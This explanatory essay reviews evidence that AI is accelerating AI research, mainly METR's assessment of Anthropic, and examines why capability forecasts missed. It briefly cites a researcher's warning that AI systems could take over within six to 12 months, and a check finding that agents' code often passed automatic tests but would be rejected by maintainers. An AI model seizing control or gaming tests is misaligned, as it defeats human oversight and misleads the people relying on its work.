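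METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

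Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence other than the index, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, a condition that is easily omitted. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

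The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Either way, the estimate of 1.9 covers only Anthropic, and the evidence for an acceleration across the industry is weaker.

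### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of how fast training methods were improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

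Readers can therefore examine the index but not the other evidence that persuaded METR. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In a report published in August, the company called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

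The measured difference is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to crossing such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

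Progress can speed up without AI's help, because a company hires more people, buys more computers or has a run of good ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that means AI added 80% of the old pace and everything else added 20%.

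The 80% is a subjective guess, as METR says. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more of them.

Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, even this figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves.

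METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had been just as wary in May, when it reviewed a staff survey Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. That survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

A twelvefold gain for individuals can produce only a twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of building a model 12 times faster and doesn't change the other 45%. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the old time, or about half. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times faster. Further acceleration depends on AI taking over more of the remaining work, such as choosing what to try.

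Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Extrapolating from these figures, Todd projected that AI would lead the research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

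The extrapolation is risky. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take, which may differ from their importance, and some of the ratings come from Claude. The easiest work was probably handed over first. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

### A lasting change or a single jump

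The timing of Anthropic's speed-up has another possible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's best scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models were arriving. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up this way until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast.

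On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Anthropic may have been later to use large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents then were not good enough.

This account fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and its view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why METR, after seeing the internal evidence, thought AI was the main cause by October 2026.

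The growth rate of combined revenue can also rise without any single company growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

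Another possibility is that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's early version, suggests that it belonged to a new, larger class of models. If so, progress might then return to something closer to its old pace. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

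Data from unreleased models make a single jump harder to believe. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models do not. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the line after it was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised this to 1.69. Dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently, though the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise.

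### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. This is about half the seven months METR had measured for 2019 to 2025, but only slightly less than the four months it had suggested for 2024. The horizon grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four.

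If the whole field had doubled its pace since October 2025, the doubling time should have fallen from four months to about two. The chart therefore supports a speed-up that began around 2024 better than it supports a second one in 2026. However, a line fitted through several years of models can hide a recent change, and long tasks are hard to measure. In METR's revised task set of January 2026, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from people, and the rest had estimated times.

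The models did worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR staff had rejected every new test the models designed for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning relies on checking results many times. A computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times during training, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

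Epoch AI had similarly found that progress had accelerated on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. But with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, a change would have been hard to detect.

Judgment may become the bottleneck in AI research. The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, OpenAI researchers still criticised their agents' judgment and said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people. They said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

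### Success rates on real work

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a post that estimated how often agents finished tasks given to them by the company's own researchers without human intervention. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work, the rates rise even when the agents stay the same. If they respond to better agents by handing over harder work, the rates understate the improvement. Results also vary greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming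 tasks for inference (running a finished model).

In a September post, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had met its goal, announced the previous autumn, of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures make that claim look generous, because an agent that finishes about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone may sometimes manage one of these longer tasks, especially with help, but not reliably. OpenAI also cautioned that overall progress would probably be slower than its measures of agent use and code suggested.

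In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues against METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it, citing the November figures and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (the developer's published description of the model). The chart is influential. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

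Naam argues that earlier forecasters did their best without data from real work, and that they should change their minds now that such data exist. Naam converts scores on the Epoch index into time horizons, which gives the best model on 1 September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

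The ratios shrink to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when Naam matches each company's figure to the index score of the same model. The larger ratios therefore seem to be about four times as high because they compare the companies' models with a stronger one.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar result. For each month, the table uses the same type of curve as METR, drawn through the two success rates, with tasks placed at the middle of their time ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

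| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2 hours 10 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% column extrapolates far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the October result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Growth also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. At 50%, the horizon doubled roughly every five months, not far from the pace of METR's chart, while at 80% it barely grew. Naam's claim that progress on real work is much slower than forecast therefore holds at 80% success but looks much weaker at 50%.

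### Three objections to Naam's comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The 26.7-hour figure is indeed a conversion, and is beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. But replacing it with the longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May, 3.1 hours, still leaves a gap of about 15-fold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures, and criticises it for this. A lead could explain the best model's high score, but not a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and work for the same model.

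The most serious objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to use data it has no permission to open. If 30% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. Counting only the feasible tasks would then raise October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 78, or to about 33 if 15% are impossible. This problem affects METR's tasks much less, because people have completed most of them. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's researchers finish the same tasks in the expected time, so the correction could be small or large.

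Benchmark success can also be worth less than it appears. METR's *Notes* describe a check of AI agents' code that had passed the automatic tests for SWE-bench Verified problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Naam is therefore right that an employer cannot infer from a benchmark horizon how long a task an agent can handle alone. But a constant gap would only delay progress on real work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon 33 times shorter is about 18 months behind. The argument about acceleration depends on whether horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, and seven months of data on a changing mix of tasks cannot show whether they do.

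### Measurements that would help to decide

The most useful measurement would be how often AI succeeds on a fixed sample of real research tasks, repeated every few months, with skilled people attempting the same tasks. The fixed sample would remove the effect of changes in which tasks people delegate to AI, and the human attempts would show how many tasks are impossible. Results from Anthropic would be especially informative because the evidence of acceleration is strongest there.

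Comparing companies would help to identify the cause. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, which ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October. If agents sped up Anthropic's progress, OpenAI's index scores should also start to rise faster again. If nostalgebraist is right, they won't necessarily do so, because OpenAI already had its speed-up in 2024.

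The shape of Anthropic's own line also helps distinguish between the possible causes. If better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, the line should get steeper with each generation. A late gain from reasoning training would make the line steeper once, after which it would stay straight. Dprkay adds that some of the other causes cannot grow for long, since a company can afford to double its spending on agents only a few more times.

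After a delay, Anthropic could also publish the redacted estimates of how fast its training methods are improving, which would by then be less useful to competitors. The estimates would show whether a given amount of computing now produces better models, which the index measures only indirectly.

Discoveries offer evidence of AI progress that does not depend on benchmarks. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. Such counts need checking. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

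### How forecasters reacted

METR's assessment surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's central estimates are right, the factor was about 1.8. Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR had not taken the companies' earlier statements seriously.

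Forecasts of what comes next appear to differ by more than 20 years, but they refer to different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | At least even odds by the end of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat less than even odds by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a company goal) |
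| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
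| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's odds, but Mowshowitz disagrees with the group and puts the chance for 2027 below 50%. The group has moved a long way since early 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, was 2029.

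Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, explained a similar change of view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is strong evidence about problems whose answers a computer can check, but weaker evidence about research that depends on judgment.

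The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most alarming estimate, that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. He was describing a risk, not the date he thinks most likely, so his estimate shouldn't be compared with the medians in the table.

Erdil, also an AI researcher, took the more cautious side in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Erdil's median was 2040, but Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, an outcome that others treat as likely.

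The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment and the year's largest results in mathematics, so its forecasts may already be outdated. Its milestone is also much broader than automated AI research, because it includes the work of lawyers, managers and doctors where that work is mainly non-physical. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 could accept the panel's median only by believing that the resulting systems would need another two decades to master other professions. Patel expects that step to take about two years.

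## Why capability forecasts missed

Most of the inaccurate forecasts about language, programming and mathematics were too low, while several about AI in everyday work were too high. The causes overlap, and researchers have measured only some of them, so estimates of how much each one mattered rest partly on judgment.

### Straight lines through curved scores

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A typical benchmark has a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. As AI systems steadily improve, they solve the easy problems one by one, then the many medium ones within a short time, and finally the hardest.

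Converting scores to log-odds straightens this curve. If a system solves a share p of the problems, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 2% has odds of 1 to 49 and log-odds of −3.9, while a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Each extra unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the log-odds of a benchmark score also rise linearly with a model's capability.

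Suppose a score starts at 2% and gains one unit of log-odds every half-year:

| Months from start | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain in log-odds | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% |
| Straight line through the first two scores | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 22% |

The systems in this example improve at a constant rate, yet a straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast that is 67 points too low after three years. Todd blames this mistake for some of his own low forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

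The choice of scale can make a large difference to a forecast, as results on FrontierMath show. The best score was 2% in November 2024, and Bengio and colleagues put GPT-5, released the following August, at about 25%. The score therefore rose by 2.8 units of log-odds in nine months. At the same rate in log-odds, it would have reached about 95% in September 2026, and it was actually 94%. LEAP's experts expected 75% at the end of 2030.

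But the same calculation gives nearly 60% for the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%. A benchmark that fits is also easy to find once the results are known. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who applied S-curve reasoning to SWE-bench Verified overestimated the score, because log-odds need not rise at a constant rate. The curve can also level off below 100% if some questions are faulty.

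The curve doesn't fully explain the most famous miss either. The Hypermind crowd's forecast for MATH in 2022 would have been badly wrong about the pace on any scale. It implied a gain of about 0.7 units of log-odds, and the actual gain was 2.6.

### A choice between two trends

Forecasters in 2025 could extend either a long-run trend or a faster recent one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Over two years, the slower trend adds 12 points and the faster one 28. If the faster trend continues, a forecaster who averages the two and expects 20 points will be 8 points too low, equivalent to about seven months of progress.

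Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. When he published the first in March 2025, there was little evidence for the faster trend. Epoch AI lists only three reasoning models that had set records on its index by the end of that month: o1-mini, o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There were also good reasons to expect progress to return to the slower trend. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that if the gains came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, companies could probably keep that up for little more than another year. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that the gains came mainly from using more computing power when running the models, in which case progress would also soon return to its pre-2024 rate.

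The recent trend is sometimes the worse guide. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 2.5-fold a year since then. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have expected a 36-fold increase, while Epoch AI's estimate implies an increase of about sixfold.

Splitting the difference was therefore a reasonable way to choose a single number, but it was a mistake to treat that number as the likely outcome. If each trend has an even chance of continuing, 20 points is a fair average of 12 and 28, but the result will probably be close to either 12 or 28. The forecast's range should then include both.

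A year later, the data were still inconclusive. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of four measures. Several curves that steepen continuously did almost as well on individual measures, but they imply much faster future progress.

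### Inputs that grew faster than forecasters assumed

More computing power and money make better models possible, so forecasters who expect these inputs to stop growing will usually underestimate AI's abilities. The first four rows of the table come from *Trends in AI*, and the last two from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
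| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Rising revenue helps pay for this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

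Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the largest training run up to 2030 to cost less than $200 million. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Algorithmic efficiency, the saving in compute from better methods, may have grown faster than the two- to sixfold a year that Bengio and colleagues report. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, Ho's range means that each year's largest training run is equivalent to between 10 and 250 of the previous year's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark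 score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms.

The efficiency estimates are uncertain, and using them to explain the missed forecasts is partly circular. Researchers infer efficiency from how much better models perform than expected for their compute, so an unexpected jump in scores is recorded as an unexpected gain in efficiency, whatever caused it.

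Some of the measured efficiency gains may also be a by-product of growing compute. An earlier estimate put the gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but in small training runs Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forecasters who project compute and efficiency separately and then multiply them may be counting some of the same growth twice.

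Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020, so anyone who looked could have seen the trend. The Metaculus crowd even overestimated growth in computing hardware. Compute is also a poor explanation for the misses of 2025, because GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Ho thinks better training data more likely explains that year's gains. Faster-growing inputs therefore explain the low forecasts of 2021 and 2022 better than the later ones.

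### New methods

A trend reflects the methods people used during the period it covers. If someone finds a better method, progress can outpace the trend without any unusual growth in compute.

An early example is step-by-step prompting, which asks a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that on mathematical word problems this beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Anyone who had tried it on a small model would have concluded that it didn't work. Similarly, training models to follow written instructions made those with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped much larger ones. Other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

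Reinforcement learning for reasoning had a larger effect. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In another study, listed in its *AI software progress*, Epoch AI concluded that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

The timing casts some doubt on this explanation. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in time horizons to February or March 2024, at least six months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 on Epoch's own index but to October 2024 on METR's measure. There are too few models to date the change precisely enough to identify its cause.

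Long trends also reflect earlier changes in method. METR's seven-month doubling time, for example, covers models from GPT-2 to the first reasoning models. Forecasters who extend that trend assume that researchers will keep finding new methods at about the usual rate. A new method therefore explains why their forecasts were too low only if it improved capabilities more than earlier methods did, as reinforcement learning for reasoning probably did.

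Experts can wrongly expect to need a new method when a larger model would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested a different design might be needed. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much training compute.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows over more than seven orders of magnitude. But particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

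Some abilities improved abruptly as models were scaled up. In three-digit addition, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, refers to a list of 137 such abilities.

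Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits, the model must get all of them right, and errors in different digits are independent:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
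| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

Scores in the middle column jump from near failure to near mastery, while the underlying skill improves gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give no credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image-processing systems by choosing a suitable metric.

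Wei and colleagues had already found that small models were assigning higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near zero, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise. Wei says in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. The computer scientist Tianshi Li points out that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when.

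Some jumps also appear under more than one metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance began to improve at the same point whether measured by accuracy, the probability given to the right answer or the Brier score. A review of more recent work, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

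Experiments with small models suggest why it is hard to predict when a model will gain an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models acquired abilities abruptly, at points in training that depended on their random starting values. Each ability appeared when a model learned a pattern of which parts of a text to connect. Copying these patterns into an earlier version of a model could make the ability appear sooner. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more often.

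Such internal signs can give warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used them to predict when abilities would appear in small models. In two final tests on new set-ups, the predicted ranges contained the result in 19 of 20 training runs. But the method works only for abilities whose early signs researchers already know. Its simplest version also gave a false alarm in all ten runs of a set-up designed to mislead it.

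Bengio and colleagues conclude that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily. They say researchers disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

When a metric decides a forecasting question, forecasters have to predict jumps in the score even if the metric itself causes them. Partial-credit scores could have helped them anticipate these jumps, but can't be recovered from a published accuracy figure. However, emergence probably explains little of the best-known misses. GPT-3 already scored well above chance on MMLU in 2020, so the contestants in 2021 were forecasting how fast a known ability would improve.

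### Why some forecasts were too high

Forecasters who assume that laboratory results carry over to ordinary work can overestimate AI's practical abilities even when they are right about benchmarks. RE-Bench sets its problems one at a time and gives quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and, as Epoch AI notes, millions of lines of code. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI, although they believed it made them more productive. That result predates current agents, but Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' own work suggests a gap remained in 2026.

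Revenue is one practical measure that has not lagged behind. Even AI Digest's optimistic respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers were evidently willing to pay for imperfect tools much sooner than forecasters had expected.

Company leaders also have an incentive to promise rapid progress, because bold forecasts can attract investors, staff and customers. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. But it is hard to tell how much of a leader's forecast comes from incentives and how much from honest optimism, and leaders also know about unpublished results. If Todd is right that they were only a little too optimistic, ignoring them would be a mistake. Incentives also can't explain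 why AI Digest's respondents, who had no product to sell, overestimated SWE-bench scores.

### Surprises selected in hindsight

Even well-calibrated forecasters can seem biased in one direction because people mostly repeat the most dramatic failures. Suppose forecasters answer 100 questions and give each a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. If they are perfectly calibrated, about ten results will be above their ranges and ten below. A writer could argue persuasively that everyone underestimated AI by citing only the first ten, or that everyone overestimated it by citing only the other ten.

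Selecting questions that forecasters got wrong can't explain the misses in the forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. This kind of selection matters more for lists of failed predictions that people compile afterwards.

Even when their questions were written in advance, the contests tested foresight mainly in areas where AI was likely to improve fastest. Organisers need tasks with clear scores and room for improvement, and companies can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Tasks such as organising a wedding are harder to score and less likely to appear.

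### Which errors forecasters can correct

The easiest error to correct is the choice of scale, since any forecaster can convert percentages to log-odds. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected this error and stopped taking the midpoint between trends, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Forecasters can also test their trend lines on results they set aside, as Epoch AI did, and check for newer scores before they start. Organisers can reduce selection by fixing the questions in advance and publishing every result.

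The inputs to AI progress are partly predictable. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in compute and investment among the more informative signals, because they reflect hardware economics and the bets of people with money at stake. But Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut spending sharply if their investments don't produce enough revenue, so forecasts of compute depend partly on what investors will tolerate.

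Forecasters could in principle also correct for the gap between benchmarks and useful work, but only with regular data from real workplaces. Epoch AI suspects that the AI Digest respondents predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

Forecasters cannot know which new method will succeed, or when an ability will appear if it has no known early signs. They can only widen their forecast ranges to allow for this uncertainty. Outsiders also cannot correct for results that companies keep secret, as GPT-4's MMLU score was in 2022.

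Practice may help AI forecasters less than it helps forecasters in other fields. Weather forecasters can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather, but Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasters have few resolved predictions to learn from. Benchmarks also saturate so fast that by the time forecasters have learned how quickly scores rise on one, they often have to switch to another.

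## How well AI's effects on society were foreseen

Predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting how it will affect society. An ability changes society only if it is cheap enough, people who want it can get it and choose to use it, and the law allows it or can't stop it. People also react, for example by trusting online messages less. Suppose an effect needs five conditions to hold by a certain date, and each has an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the effect is unlikely even though each condition is likely.

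Forecasters can also miss effects, because people find uses for a technology that nobody had in mind. A 2018 report on AI misuse and OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 were early attempts to foresee AI's effects, and both are now old enough to check.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. Its 26 authors included Jacob Steinhardt, who later commissioned the Hypermind contest, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecasts run to early 2023. They deliberately left out accidents and indirect effects such as mass unemployment.

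Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would lower the cost of attacks. A criminal who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people fools few of them. Spear phishing, in which the criminal researches one victim and writes a message to suit, works better but takes skilled labour. If AI does the research and the writing, the criminal can send tailored messages to many people. They therefore expected more attackers, more frequent attacks and a wider range of victims, and they applied similar reasoning to hacking, propaganda and surveillance.

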